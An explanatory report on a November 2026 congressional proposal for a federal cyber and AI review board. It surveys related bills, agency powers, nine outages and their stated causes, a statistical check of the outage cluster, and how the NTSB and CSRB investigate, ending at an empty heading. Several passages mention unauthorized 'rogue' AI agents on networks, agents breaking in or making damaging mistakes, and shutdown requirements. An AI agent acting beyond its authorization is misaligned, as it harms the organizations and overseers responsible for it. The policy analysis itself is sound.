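# The November 2026 bill for a cyber and AI review board

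## The bill and the institutions it involves

In mid-November 2026, members of the US Congress from both parties proposed a federal board to review cyber and AI incidents. A review board investigates serious failures and recommends changes, without deciding guilt or liability. The best-known American example is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. The proposal came during a run of computer outages in aviation, banking and communications. It was accompanied by two related ideas, safeguards for the AI agents that federal agencies use and closer coordination between technology providers and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Rep. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, had already called for developers to share dangerous AI models with the government before releasing them.

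### What lawmakers proposed

*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported the plan on 18 November in Nextgov/FCW, a trade publication on federal technology. The bill's main measure is a federal board that would cover both cyber and AI.

The safeguards concern AI agents inside federal agencies. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs or using accounts, with little step-by-step human direction. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) quotes Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, contrasting "AI that answers questions" with "AI that takes actions". His examples of the second kind were financial transactions, transportation systems and cyber defense and offense. A chatbot can tell an office worker how to reset a password, while an agent with the right account can reset it. An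 agent's mistake therefore takes effect at once, without a person having to act on it first.

The remaining proposal would strengthen coordination between CISA and technology providers, the companies whose software and services agencies and businesses run on.

These are aims, and the board's strength would depend on details found only in the bill text, such as who sits on it and whether it can demand documents. Similar bills are a poor guide to those details. Without the text, it is also unclear whether the agent safeguards and the CISA coordination are parts of the board bill or separate bills that lawmakers announced alongside it. DiMolfetta wrote that lawmakers "are also proposing" them, which could mean either. The difference matters because Congress could pass a separate bill on agents without advancing the board bill out of committee.

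Readers can confirm the bill's formal name and number, its sponsors in each party, its committee and its current status in its entry on Congress.gov, the official record of federal legislation. Several of the bills below appeared within days of this one, but their details may not apply to it.

### Bills that are easy to confuse with it

Sen. Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, had proposed a federal investigative board two months earlier. According to Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, it would examine AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at companies such as OpenAI. That seems narrower than a board for cyber and AI incidents in general. A cyberattack that didn't involve AI would probably fall under the November board but not Markey's, though this depends on the definitions in the two texts.

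Readers are more likely to confuse the review board bill with one from Gottheimer. On 18 November, the day of DiMolfetta's report, Gottheimer and Rep. Vince Fong, a California Republican, announced legislation on the government's cyber defenses in a release that Targeted News Service carried. The date matches, the sponsors come from both parties, and the subject is close to the coordination proposal. But Gottheimer's office presented the legislation as extra capacity for CISA, and the headline didn't mention a board. It could be part of the same package or a separate effort. Until the bill text or list of sponsors settles the question, his sponsorship of the CISA bill is not a reason to call him a sponsor of the review board.

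Lawmakers may have reused parts of the Stop Rogue AI Act in the November bill's agent safeguards, but the shared subject does not show that they did. Rep. Josh Gottheimer and Rep. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced that act in September to cover agents in both business and federal networks. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, says the act is needed because most organizations cannot reliably count the unauthorized agents on their networks, trace their makers or tell which data and accounts those agents can reach. Employees can switch agents on, vendors can deploy them, and some arrive embedded in other companies' software.

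Two more bills followed within a week of the board proposal, and Targeted News Service carried both announcements. The table lists the measures that a reader following the news is most likely to see.

| Measure | Lawmakers | Date (2026) | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown bill | Lieu, Moran | July | Developers would have to be able to shut a model down immediately |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Gottheimer, Lawler | 9 September | Businesses and agencies would be able to see dangerous agents in their networks and stop them |
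| Markey's board bill | Markey | September | A federal board for AI-driven cyberattacks and companies' oversight failures |
| CISA capacity bill | Gottheimer, Fong | 18 November | More capacity for CISA |
| Cyber Resilience for Critical Infrastructure Act | Whitesides, Gottheimer | 19 November | Help for utilities, hospitals and water systems to patch faster and wall off what they cannot patch quickly |
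| RSI Safety Act | Gottheimer, Moran | 24 November | Answers for the government on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems |

### Gottheimer and the call for review before release

Gottheimer is the ranking member, or senior minority-party member, of the House intelligence subcommittee that oversees cyber matters and the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service. He also co-chairs the House Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Innovation Economy with Lieu and Rep. Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. The commission is a party body. His office's *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists crafting the Democratic agenda on AI and educating the Democratic caucus among the commission's purposes. The commission gives Gottheimer a platform on AI policy but, unlike a House committee,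 cannot advance a bill.

The call for mandatory review predates the board proposal. On 2 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order on AI, and Rep. Josh Gottheimer objected the same day that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth." His office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (2026) proposes requiring developers of powerful frontier models with dangerous capabilities to share them with the government and relevant operators of critical infrastructure before public release. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given time. Gottheimer's examples of danger were cybersecurity risks and the potential to create novel bioweapons.

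Gottheimer cited Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, in arguing that developers should be required to share dangerous models with the government. He said that after Anthropic announced Mythos, "good actors" showed they would work with the government quickly and voluntarily to protect vulnerable organizations. Other developers might not. The argument is sound but limited, since a voluntary scheme covers only the developers who volunteer. Sharing a model lets officials see it but doesn't let them delay or forbid its release, and the June statement asks only for sharing. The argument also leaves open who decides whether a model is dangerous enough to be covered. If the developer decides, a careless one can avoid the duty by not examining its model closely. If the government decides, it needs access to models that may turn out to be harmless.

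None of the three November proposals that DiMolfetta described would require models to be submitted for review before release. A board begins work after something has gone wrong, and rules for agents govern how an agency uses an existing system. Unless the bill text contains such a requirement, mandatory review remains Gottheimer's separate demand.

### What CISA, NIST and CAISI can compel

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), defends the networks of civilian federal agencies and helps the companies and local governments that run critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Federal law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security issue binding directives, which CISA administers. A directive can require every civilian federal agency to fix a particular flaw by a particular date. The directives do not apply to the military's or the intelligence agencies' own systems,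 or to private companies.

CISA's powers over companies are much narrower. It can subpoena records that identify the owner of a vulnerable system so that it can warn them. A 2022 law also directs it to write rules requiring critical infrastructure operators to report major cyber incidents within 72 hours, and allows it to subpoena operators that fail to report. None of these powers lets CISA tell a software company how to test a change before sending it to customers. Technology providers' coordination with CISA will therefore remain largely voluntary unless Congress changes the law.

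Coordination also takes staff. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) reports that about 1,000 workers have left CISA and that three senior House Democrats responded with a bill ordering an assessment of what the remaining workforce can do. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House hearing on 18 November that CISA could still meet its mission because of new technology. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that Mullin did not identify the technology and had no update on hiring, although committee members of both parties pressed for more personnel. His testimony is weak evidence that CISA could take on more work at its present size.

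The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Department of Commerce, writes technical standards and guidance. It also runs the National Vulnerability Database, a catalog of known software flaws that organizations worldwide use to check their systems. Rep. Ross's office (2026) describes a bill that would direct NIST to update the database's definitions and processes to keep pace with AI. NIST does not regulate companies. Its standards become mandatory when another authority requires them, as federal law does for the security of civilian agencies' systems, or when a customer writes them into a contract.

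The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, tests AI models. The Commerce Department founded it as the US AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. CAISI has worked with developers under voluntary agreements, and it has no general power to demand access to a model or delay a release. It is an obvious candidate to carry out the review that Gottheimer wants, but Congress would first have to require developers to cooperate.

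### Outages and cyber incidents

A cyber incident is an event that harms the security of a computer system, such as a thief copying a hospital's records or an intruder locking a city out of its own files. Many outages have other causes, such as a broken cable, an expired certificate, or a patch that goes wrong. A patch is a software change that fixes a flaw, often a security flaw, but it can also break the program it changes.

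The November outages show how easily outages and attacks are confused. Gottheimer's 18 November release referred to "last week's attacks," apparently meaning these outages. At the House hearing that day, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, FBI Deputy Director Christopher Raia and Mullin repeatedly testified that there was no evidence of malicious cyberattacks behind the outages, and administration witnesses pointed to patching, as Starks reported. Rep. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, answered that the outages were still "connected to cybersecurity," since everyone was rushing to patch against a rising number of attacks. Walkinshaw and the officials can both be right, because a company can break its own service while fixing a security hole, without anyone attacking it.

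The Homeland Security Act, the law under which CISA operates, defines an incident as an occurrence that jeopardizes a system or its information "without lawful authority." An airline has lawful authority to install its supplier's patch on its own computers, so an outage caused by that patch may not count as an incident. If the bill used this definition without adding outages, the board could be unable to investigate the kind of failure that was in the news when lawmakers proposed the board.

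## What caused the November 2026 outages

Nine large organizations suffered outages in the six days before news of the review board proposal. Officials and politicians soon attributed them all to a rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The organizations' own accounts are more varied. One outage followed a security patch, another began when a technician forced through the installation of a network device, and three organizations gave no cause in the days that followed. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026), a post on a blog about software failures, collects the early reports on all nine.

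### Microsoft's email outage

Exchange Online, the Microsoft 365 service that stores customers' email and calendars, failed at about 12:35 p.m. Eastern time on Thursday 12 November. *Massive Microsoft outage disrupts businesses, government agencies worldwide* (Deutscher, 2026) reported trouble in more than 70 countries. American courts postponed cases, a British pharmacy association warned of slower prescriptions, and an electric vehicle maker moved its earnings call to the following Monday. Parts of Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting program, also failed because they use data in Exchange inboxes.

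Service began to return early on Friday, first in Asia and the Pacific, and the outage lasted about a day. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, put the number of users without email at 450 million. That figure probably includes everyone who relied on the service, whether or not they tried to open their email during the outage.

Microsoft's explanation grew more detailed over several days. At about noon on Friday, the company blamed a problem from an earlier network capacity upgrade, which had surfaced only after a recent network change. On Monday, Microsoft executive Charles Lamanna posted a shortened version of the preliminary post-incident report, and customers received the full version. According to Deutscher's summary, the company attributed the failure to two bugs in the software that runs its network. One had gone unnoticed for three months,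 and the other had appeared the day before the outage. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists a recent server update, a bug that overwhelmed the servers, and a shortage of server capacity with an unrelated cause.

The three-month-old bug was what engineers call a latent fault, a flaw that does no harm until another event triggers it. By then, the people who introduced it may have forgotten the change. The damage seems to have required several conditions at once, so calling any one of them "the cause" would be misleading. Patching was part of the repair. At 2:30 a.m. on Friday, Microsoft reported progress after patching a faulty configuration that handled sign-ins and traffic routing.

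### The FAA ground stop

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, halted departures nationwide on the afternoon of Friday 13 November. The technical problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern, according to the FAA's question-and-answer page, *Nationwide Ground Stop*. Radar and communications became unstable at 17 of the 22 centers that guide aircraft between airports, and traffic did not resume until 8:15 p.m., according to Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*. It was the longest nationwide ground stop since the attacks of 11 September 2001.

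The FAA counted about 12,462 canceled flights but said the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026) reports more than 18,000 disrupted flights and 1.5 million affected passengers over three days.

FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford explained the failure to a House subcommittee on 1 December, according to the Altoona Mirror's *FAA leader explains air disruption to Congress* (2026). The agency is replacing old network equipment. At a remote radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, its contractor L3Harris was installing a device that lets older parts of the network communicate with newer ones. Technicians had tried and failed to install it on 21 October. When they returned on 13 November, the device had trouble joining the network because the main fiber-optic line was faulty. A technician who didn't know about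 the fault "ultimately forced it through," Bedford said. This set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, and the flood spread to control centers across the country.

The flood amounted to roughly 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. Modern equipment would normally handle that, but parts of the FAA's network use technology from the 1980s. The network became stable again once L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas.

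The parties disagree about which component was at fault. L3Harris (2026) blames an incompatibility between two types of router, the devices that direct traffic through a network, and says a recent switch from copper to fiber made it worse. The contractor has asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change without naming the company. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns the device maker Juniper, replied that its device "performed exactly as it was configured and did not fail." Burke (2026) reported in *L3Harris Technologies* that HPE also said it doesn't make the router that needs the change. Juniper devices are replacing equipment from Cisco, which has declined to comment.

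Bedford's account falls somewhere between these. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) reports that he called a bad installation the preliminary root cause. He also told the subcommittee that the failure exposed a "design flaw" that nobody had noticed until three elements combined at the same moment. His account seems the most plausible. The government says 68 similar Juniper devices had been installed without trouble, and a defective product would probably have failed somewhere else first. A well-designed network also shouldn't let one bad installation in Arkansas disrupt 17 control centers.

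All of these companies have money or reputation at stake, including L3Harris, whose $1.7 billion contract for the upgrade could grow to $3.5 billion. Yet they agree that the trouble began with an equipment upgrade, and none of them mentions a security patch. Bedford had earlier described such replacements as "ordinary course-of-business stuff." There is a precedent from 2009, when an FAA outage delayed 820 flights. The Transportation Department's inspector general traced it to a router that a technician from Harris, a predecessor of L3Harris, had misconfigured.

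### From Workday to Marriott

The other seven outages were smaller or left less of a public record. The early accounts Hochstein gathered mostly describe what failed but not how long the outages lasted.

Workday, which provides payroll and personnel software, went down on the same Friday as the FAA. The company keeps a standby copy of its systems for emergencies. According to customers and news outlets relaying Workday's explanation, services at the standby site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases, which made records inconsistent. One trade outlet attributed this to a test of the backup system. Hochstein could not find a public report from Workday.

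Also on Friday, Anthropic reported elevated errors in its Claude chatbot, its coding tool and the interface that programmers use to reach its models. It gave no cause in its status notices. Haranas names Anthropic among the organizations that Microsoft's outage affected, but losing office email would not by itself explain errors in Claude.

On Monday 16 November, United Airlines lost several applications its pilots use, including crew messaging and the system that supplies an aircraft's final weight before departure. Deutscher reported a 30-minute disruption affecting fewer than 150 flights, while the Associated Press described an outage of an hour and a half. The longer figure may include the delays that followed. United said the problem was technical and gave no more specific cause.

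JPMorgan Chase had trouble the same day, which it blamed on a "software bug in on-premise hardware systems," meaning machines in its own facilities rather than a cloud provider's. The bug delayed transfers through Zelle, a service that moves money between accounts at different banks, so customers elsewhere were also affected. Chase said there was no evidence that the problem was "cyber-related," but it did not say how the bug got into its systems or what triggered it.

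The NSA's outage on Tuesday 17 November affected NSANet, the internal network on which staff exchange classified information. The NSA (2026) published a one-sentence statement that it had "experienced temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance." Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton blamed a software patch. According to reporting cited by Hochstein, the patch was meant to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language common on websites, that became known in October.

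Apple's iCloud storage, Apple Pay and App Store also failed on Tuesday, and Apple blamed an internal update. Marriott customers had trouble signing in to the hotel company's website and app that day. Marriott acknowledged the problem, but the early coverage gave no cause.

### Whether attackers caused the outages

No public evidence suggests that an attack caused the outages. Clayton said on 17 November that officials had "looked very closely" at the outages and ruled out cyberattacks, and Hochstein found no report of an attack in any of the nine cases. Microsoft, Apple, United and the FAA blamed technical faults.

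These denials are not equally strong. An organization can sincerely report "no evidence" of an attack on the first day because it hasn't finished looking, and companies have commercial reasons to prefer a technical fault to a break-in. For Microsoft and the FAA, the later explanations are stronger evidence than the early denials because they trace the failure through specific changes and faults, none of which required an intruder. United and Marriott gave no such explanation, so the case against an attack on them rests mainly on their statements and Clayton's assurance. His assurance is some evidence, since US intelligence agencies see much that companies do not, but the basis for it is not public.

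Much of the public discussion concerned AI, but "AI caused the outages" could mean several things. Attackers could have used AI, AI agents could have broken in on their own, or a company's own agent could have made a damaging mistake. AI could also have found so many flaws that people broke systems while hurrying to fix them. Fortune ran a headline claiming that the White House was starting to admit that "rogue AI" was attacking bank accounts and airline tickets, two days before *‘The whole internet screams at once’* (Gioino, 2026) reported the week's outage figures in the same magazine. Clayton ruled out attacks the day the headline ran, and Microsoft denied that AI agents had caused its outage. Administration officials did endorse the indirect link through hurried patching.

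### Whether a rush to patch caused them

The patching explanation is that companies have to install more patches, with less time to test each one, because AI models have found thousands of software flaws in recent months. An undetected mistake is then more likely to reach a system that people depend on. Sen. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, blamed the outages on organizations racing to patch. Clayton said companies were patching "on much larger scale." Bank executives and the NSA reportedly told Congress the same thing. Prince Kohli, the head of a software-testing company that would benefit if customers tested more, told Deutscher that companies often deploy fixes without fully understanding how they will affect connected systems.

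The mechanism is plausible because patches do break things, which is largely why safe patching methods exist. Judging whether it explains these nine outages requires knowing what caused each one.

| Outage | Stated cause | Fit with the patching explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Network software bugs, a recent change and reduced capacity | Poor |
| FAA | Installation of a network device on a faulty line | Poor |
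| Workday | Standby services wrote to live databases | Poor |
| Anthropic | None given | Unknown |
| United | None given beyond "technical" | Unknown |
| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in the bank's own machines | Possible |
| NSA | Software patch for PHP flaws | Good |
| Apple | Internal update | Possible |
| Marriott | None given | Unknown |

Only the NSA case clearly fits this explanation. Apple's update might have contained security fixes, and a patch might have introduced or exposed Chase's bug, but neither company said so. The explanation fits poorly with the Microsoft and FAA outages, which did the most visible damage. Microsoft's "recent server update" could have included security fixes, but the company traced the trouble to work on network capacity, and one of the bugs had been in place for three months.

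Even the NSA case gives less support than it first appears to the claim that patches were rushed. On 21 October, almost four weeks before its own network slowed down, the agency had published an advisory recommending critical PHP patches, and it called the maintenance scheduled and routine. It may have patched its most exposed systems sooner and left an internal network until later. But a patch going wrong during planned maintenance four weeks after a warning is an ordinary risk of running computers, and was one before AI. The early reports also don't establish that AI found these flaws.

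The day after the ground stop, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy attributed it to "contractor error or a faulty piece of equipment." Three days later, before most of the organizations had finished investigating, Clayton offered patching as a general explanation. Bedford's fuller account on 1 December supported Duffy. By then the idea of a common cause had spread, and much of the consensus on patching that Starks reported had formed before the detailed evidence came in.

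Bank executives may know things about Chase's outage that the bank hasn't published. If they told Congress that patching caused it, their account should count for more than an outsider's guess. But they also have a motive to say so, since a company that broke its systems while defending customers looks better than one that was careless.

The other reason is that patching could contribute to an outage without appearing in the stated cause. For example, a bank's engineers might spend most of October installing urgent fixes and have less time to review an unrelated database change, which then brings down the payment system in November. The bank would truthfully report a database fault. An investigator would find the link only by asking how much work the engineers had, which reviews they had skipped and whether that was unusual. Nobody has published such evidence for any of the nine outages,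 so this indirect link remains a reasonable hypothesis without direct support. Testing it would require records of how many changes each organization made per month and what share failed, before and after the increase in patching.

In each of the better-documented outages, the owner was changing or testing something. Microsoft had changed its network, the FAA's contractor was installing equipment, the NSA was patching and Apple was updating. If the trade report is right, Workday was running a test. But working systems commonly fail when somebody changes them, even in ordinary weeks. Haranas describes a six-hour outage in February at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites. A cleanup job treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses. Four changes going wrong in a week would be unsurprising with or without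 a wave of AI-discovered flaws. Blaming the wave would require evidence that organizations were making more changes than usual, or getting more of them wrong.

### What Downdetector's figures can show

No US agency publishes a count of outages, so the closest public measure is the number of reports on Downdetector, a website where people say that an app or service has stopped working. Gioino reported that Downdetector received 6.4 million US reports in the seven days ending on 17 November, about four times the usual number, and 14 million worldwide, about three times the usual number.

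Most of the US increase came from one company. Microsoft's outage drew nearly 3.9 million of those reports, or about 60 percent. Without them, the week's total would have been 2.5 million, about half again as many as the typical week of around 1.6 million implied by the fourfold increase. Chase drew about 90,000 reports, roughly 165 times its normal level, and Apple drew about 81,000. These were large numbers for each service, but together they made up less than 3 percent of the week's total. The fourfold increase therefore largely reflects how many people use Microsoft's email, and is weak evidence of whether outages in general had become more common.

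Downdetector records slightly more than one large outage a week on average, counting an outage as large when one company draws more than 50,000 US reports in a day. The week of the November outages had four. Only Christmas week and a week in June had more in the past year. These counts contradict the claim in *'Plan for more disruption, not less'* (Nield, 2026) that the November week was the worst for tech outages in 13 years, although a ranking by severity might differ. Leaving aside the pandemic years, outages in Downdetector's US and UK data have been falling since about 2022.

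Mark Giles, director of research at Ookla, which runs Downdetector, concluded from this that the week was "a bit of a coincidence" with "nothing really linking the outages." Giles knows the data better than most, but user complaints have limits that bear directly on that conclusion:

- They contain no information about causes. Someone who can't open an email has no way of telling a bad patch from a broken cable, so the absence of a visible link in the data isn't evidence that there was none.
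- They miss systems the public doesn't use. NSANet could have been down for a week without a single complaint, and passengers stuck at an airport are more likely to complain about their airline than about the FAA's network.
- They can land on the wrong company. When Chase's fault delayed Zelle transfers, a customer of another bank could reasonably have reported that bank.
- They measure annoyance better than harm. A popular app that fails for ten minutes can draw more reports than a hospital system that fails for a day.

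The decline since 2022 doesn't settle the question either. AI began finding flaws in large numbers much more recently, and a few months of extra patching failures could easily go unnoticed in a four-year trend.

Downdetector also flagged 67 US services on Tuesday 17 November, the most on any day of the year, compared with 16 on a typical day. A jump that large would be practically impossible if services failed independently, but many companies rent computing from the same few providers or rely on another company's sign-in and payment systems, so one fault can set off dozens of flags. Some of the 67 may also have been working normally while confused users complained about them. The count shows that failures and complaints spread from service to service, which is a kind of shared cause, but not necessarily the one Warner had in mind.

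### How often chance alone would produce such a week

The coincidence explanation can be checked with a short calculation. Suppose that large outages arrive independently of each other at an average rate of 1.1 a week, in line with Downdetector's "slightly more than one." The number in a given week then follows the Poisson distribution, the standard model for independent events that arrive at a steady average rate. The probability of exactly $k$ outages in a week is

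$$P(k) = \frac{1.1^k \, e^{-1.1}}{k!}$$

where $e$ is about 2.718 and $k!$ is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to $k$ (with $0!$ equal to 1). Multiplying each probability by 52 gives the number of such weeks to expect in a year.

| Large outages in the week | Probability | Expected weeks per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 17.3 |
| 1 | 36.6% | 19.0 |
| 2 | 20.1% | 10.5 |
| 3 | 7.4% | 3.8 |
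| 4 | 2.0% | 1.1 |
| 5 or more | 0.5% | 0.3 |

Any given week has about a 2.6 percent chance of four or more large outages, so such a week should occur once or twice a year. People notice that week and forget the 17 or so with no large outages. They also tend to choose where "the week" starts and ends after seeing a cluster, so they find clusters more often than the calculation predicts.

Four large outages in a week are therefore compatible with coincidence. The 2.6 percent figure is the chance of seeing such a week if outages are independent, not the chance that these outages were a coincidence. Estimating the latter would require comparing coincidence with the alternative explanations.

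If a rush to patch had doubled the rate of large outages to 2.2 a week, the same formula would give a probability of about 18 percent for a week with four or more. That is about seven times the probability under the normal rate, so the cluster counts in favor of a shared cause. How much it should change someone's mind depends on how plausible they found a doubling beforehand.

Downdetector's monthly count, however, fits a short burst of outages or bad luck better than a lasting increase. About five large outages are normal in 30 days, and a doubled rate would produce about nine. Gioino reported that the count for the 30 days to mid-November was typical, because October had been quiet. A steady rise in failed patches over the autumn should have been visible in October too. The numbers are too small to rule out any of the three explanations.

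The past year also had two weeks worse than this one, which is hard to explain by coincidence alone. If outages were independent and averaged 1.1 a week, a week with five or more would occur about once every three and a half years, and the chance of two or more such weeks in a single year would be only about 3 percent. That suggests large outages cluster somewhat more than independent events would. But the estimate is sensitive to the rate, and at 1.3 a week, which could still count as "slightly more than one," the chance rises to about 11 percent.

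Such clustering need not have anything to do with patching. One of the two worse weeks was Christmas week, when millions of people switch on new devices and use the same services at once, so a seasonal surge in demand could explain that week's outages. Outage counts alone can't distinguish shared causes like this from a rush to patch. Telling them apart would require engineering records from Chase, Apple, United, Marriott and Anthropic, none of which had published a detailed account when Hochstein compiled the list.

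## How earlier review boards investigated failures

No federal body is responsible for collecting the engineering records that would explain the November outages. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) collects such records for plane crashes and has investigated more than 154,000 aviation accidents since 1967. The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB) tried to do something similar for cyber incidents and completed three reviews between 2022 and January 2025, when DHS dismissed all its members.

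### How the NTSB investigates an accident

Congress placed the NTSB inside the Department of Transportation in 1967 and made it a separate agency in 1974. The department regulates transportation and helps run it, so crash investigators may have to criticize the department.

An investigation begins when the NTSB learns of an accident. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) requires the aircraft's operator to preserve the wreckage, the flight recorders and its own records, including internal memos about the accident. Until the NTSB takes custody, people may move wreckage only to free someone or to protect the wreckage or the public. Under the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly hides part of the aircraft can face up to ten years in prison.

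The NTSB sends a team to the site of a major accident as quickly as it can. Investigators can enter the property, copy records, question witnesses and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. They have first access to the evidence and decide how and when to test it. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) lists 529 completed readouts of recorders and other electronic devices that year, and 210 reports from the laboratory that examines broken or burned parts.

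The NTSB also relies on the companies connected to an accident. Under its party system, the lead investigator invites the manufacturer, the airline and others whose products or employees were involved in the accident to send technical experts. The FAA always takes part. The experts join groups led by NTSB investigators and sign each group's notes, adding any objections. The NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which company experts must sign, forbids them to withhold relevant information and excludes lawyers and insurers' representatives. A company that reviews its own procedures after the accident must give the NTSB the results.

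These companies help establish the facts, but NTSB staff analyze those facts. A company can submit proposed findings but has no vote on the outcome. Investigators can therefore draw on a manufacturer's knowledge of its aircraft without letting it judge itself. This safeguard is incomplete because whoever supplies the facts can influence which facts an investigative group looks for. *Fly By*, a journalistic investigation by the Arnolt Center, covers this reliance on outside help. *Safety in the Skies* (Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues, 2000) recommended ways to strengthen the party system.

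NTSB staff then write a report that reconstructs the sequence of events and gives one or more probable causes. Board members vote on the most important reports and leave the rest to senior staff. They adopted 18 of the 1,436 reports the agency completed in 2025. The NTSB's *The Investigative Process* gives 12 to 24 months as the usual target for completion.

A board can issue urgent warnings long before it finishes an investigation. In January 2025, an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan Washington National Airport, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations about helicopter traffic there five weeks later and finished the investigation a year after the crash.

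### Blame, lawsuits and recommendations

Under the agency's rules, NTSB investigations do not determine "the rights, liabilities, or blame of any person or entity," but its reports can still state plainly who failed. In January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. The NTSB found that four bolts had been missing when Boeing delivered the plane. It named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight of factory workers as the probable cause, and weak FAA enforcement as a contributing factor. The finding carried no fine or other penalty. The agency looks for ways to prevent the next accident and leaves punishment to regulators and courts.

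Federal law bars any part of an NTSB report from evidence in a civil lawsuit for damages. This protection is limited, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) distinguishes the board's report, which contains the probable cause, from the investigator's factual report. Company experts acknowledge in writing that facts from the investigation may later be used in litigation. An injured passenger's lawyer could therefore use the fact that the bolts were missing, but would need other evidence to prove that Boeing was responsible. Companies have less reason to fight the NTSB's conclusions when a jury won't read them, though cooperating can still cost them money.

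The NTSB cannot order anyone to carry out its recommendations, but recipients have implemented 82 percent of the more than 13,000 it has closed. That figure excludes recommendations that are still open, some of which have been open for years, and the rate varies by recipient and year. In 2025, the agency closed 113 recommendations as acceptably resolved and 12 as unacceptably resolved, or about 90 percent acceptable. For aviation alone, the counts were 17 and 8, or 68 percent acceptable.

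Some regulators act on far fewer recommendations. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), on the news site Trains.com, describes a journalism center's finding that the Federal Railroad Administration had acted on only five of 81 NTSB recommendations. Six months after issuing 50 recommendations on the Washington collision, the NTSB complained that the country was "no closer today to addressing many of the serious safety gaps." But companies sometimes make changes without waiting for a formal recommendation, and the NTSB counted 356 such changes in 2025.

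### How the CSRB differed

President Joe Biden ordered the CSRB created in May 2021, after Russian hackers broke into federal agencies through SolarWinds software. Its first members took their seats in February 2022. *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that the board relied on "voluntary cooperation" and could review only cases that a few senior officials assigned to it. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, adds that CISA managed, supported and funded the board.

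| | NTSB | CSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Act of Congress | Executive order |
| Place in government | Independent agency | Advisory body within DHS |
| Members | Five, confirmed by the Senate for five-year terms | Up to 20 permanent seats for part-time members from government and industry |
| Who chooses cases | Congress requires some investigations, and the NTSB chooses others | The president, the Homeland Security secretary or the CISA director |
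| Access to evidence | Subpoenas and first access | Whatever companies and agencies agreed to provide |
| Role of industry | Helps gather facts | Held seats on the board |

The CSRB may have had the authority to review accidental outages. Its charter covered "significant cyber incidents" as a 2016 presidential directive defined them. According to Hanson, that definition depends on harm to computer systems and to the country, and does not require an attacker. It is therefore broader than the Homeland Security Act's definition of an incident. But all three reviews the board completed concerned attackers or a flaw that attackers could use.

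### The three completed reviews

The first review, from February to July 2022, concerned Log4j, free software that records a program's activity and is built into thousands of products. In December 2021, researchers disclosed a flaw that let an attacker take over a computer by getting Log4j to record a specially written line of text. The board knew of no significant attacks on critical infrastructure through the flaw, but it concluded that vulnerable copies would remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer. It advised organizations to keep better inventories of their software and called for more support for the volunteers who maintain programs like Log4j. Later changes are hard to connect to this review, partly because the advice went to almost everyone who uses or writes software.

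The second review examined Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, several of them teenagers, who broke into large technology companies. It took about eight months and ended in August 2023. The board found that the group had succeeded with simple methods, such as bribing employees and taking over victims' phone numbers to receive their login codes. It recommended replacing codes sent by text message with stronger methods, and asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to press phone companies for better protection. An FCC task force later cited the review in an advisory to mobile providers. The FCC also adopted rules against phone-number hijacking in November 2023, but it had proposed them in 2021, so the board deserves only limited credit.

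The Microsoft review, published in April 2024, also took about eight months and was the most consequential. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge proof that they had signed in, then read the email of senior US officials. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and failed to retire it. The State Department, a Microsoft customer, discovered the break-in before the company did. The board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors. *Quo iisti CSRB?* (Rosenzweig, 2026) quotes the board's conclusion that Microsoft's "security culture was inadequate and requires an overhaul."

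The board never learned how the hackers obtained the key, because Microsoft didn't know either. But the board's questions led Microsoft to correct its public account before the report came out. In September 2023, the company had published a likely explanation of the theft that it later realized it couldn't support. It corrected the post only in March 2024, after the board had asked about it repeatedly. Without an outside investigator, the public might have gone on believing the first explanation.

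In May 2024, Microsoft announced that it would tie part of its senior executives' pay to progress on security. The following month its president, Brad Smith, told a House committee that the company accepted responsibility for every issue in the board's report. Microsoft had started a broad security program in November 2023, during the review, so the board probably strengthened an effort that would have existed anyway.

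### The dismissal of the board

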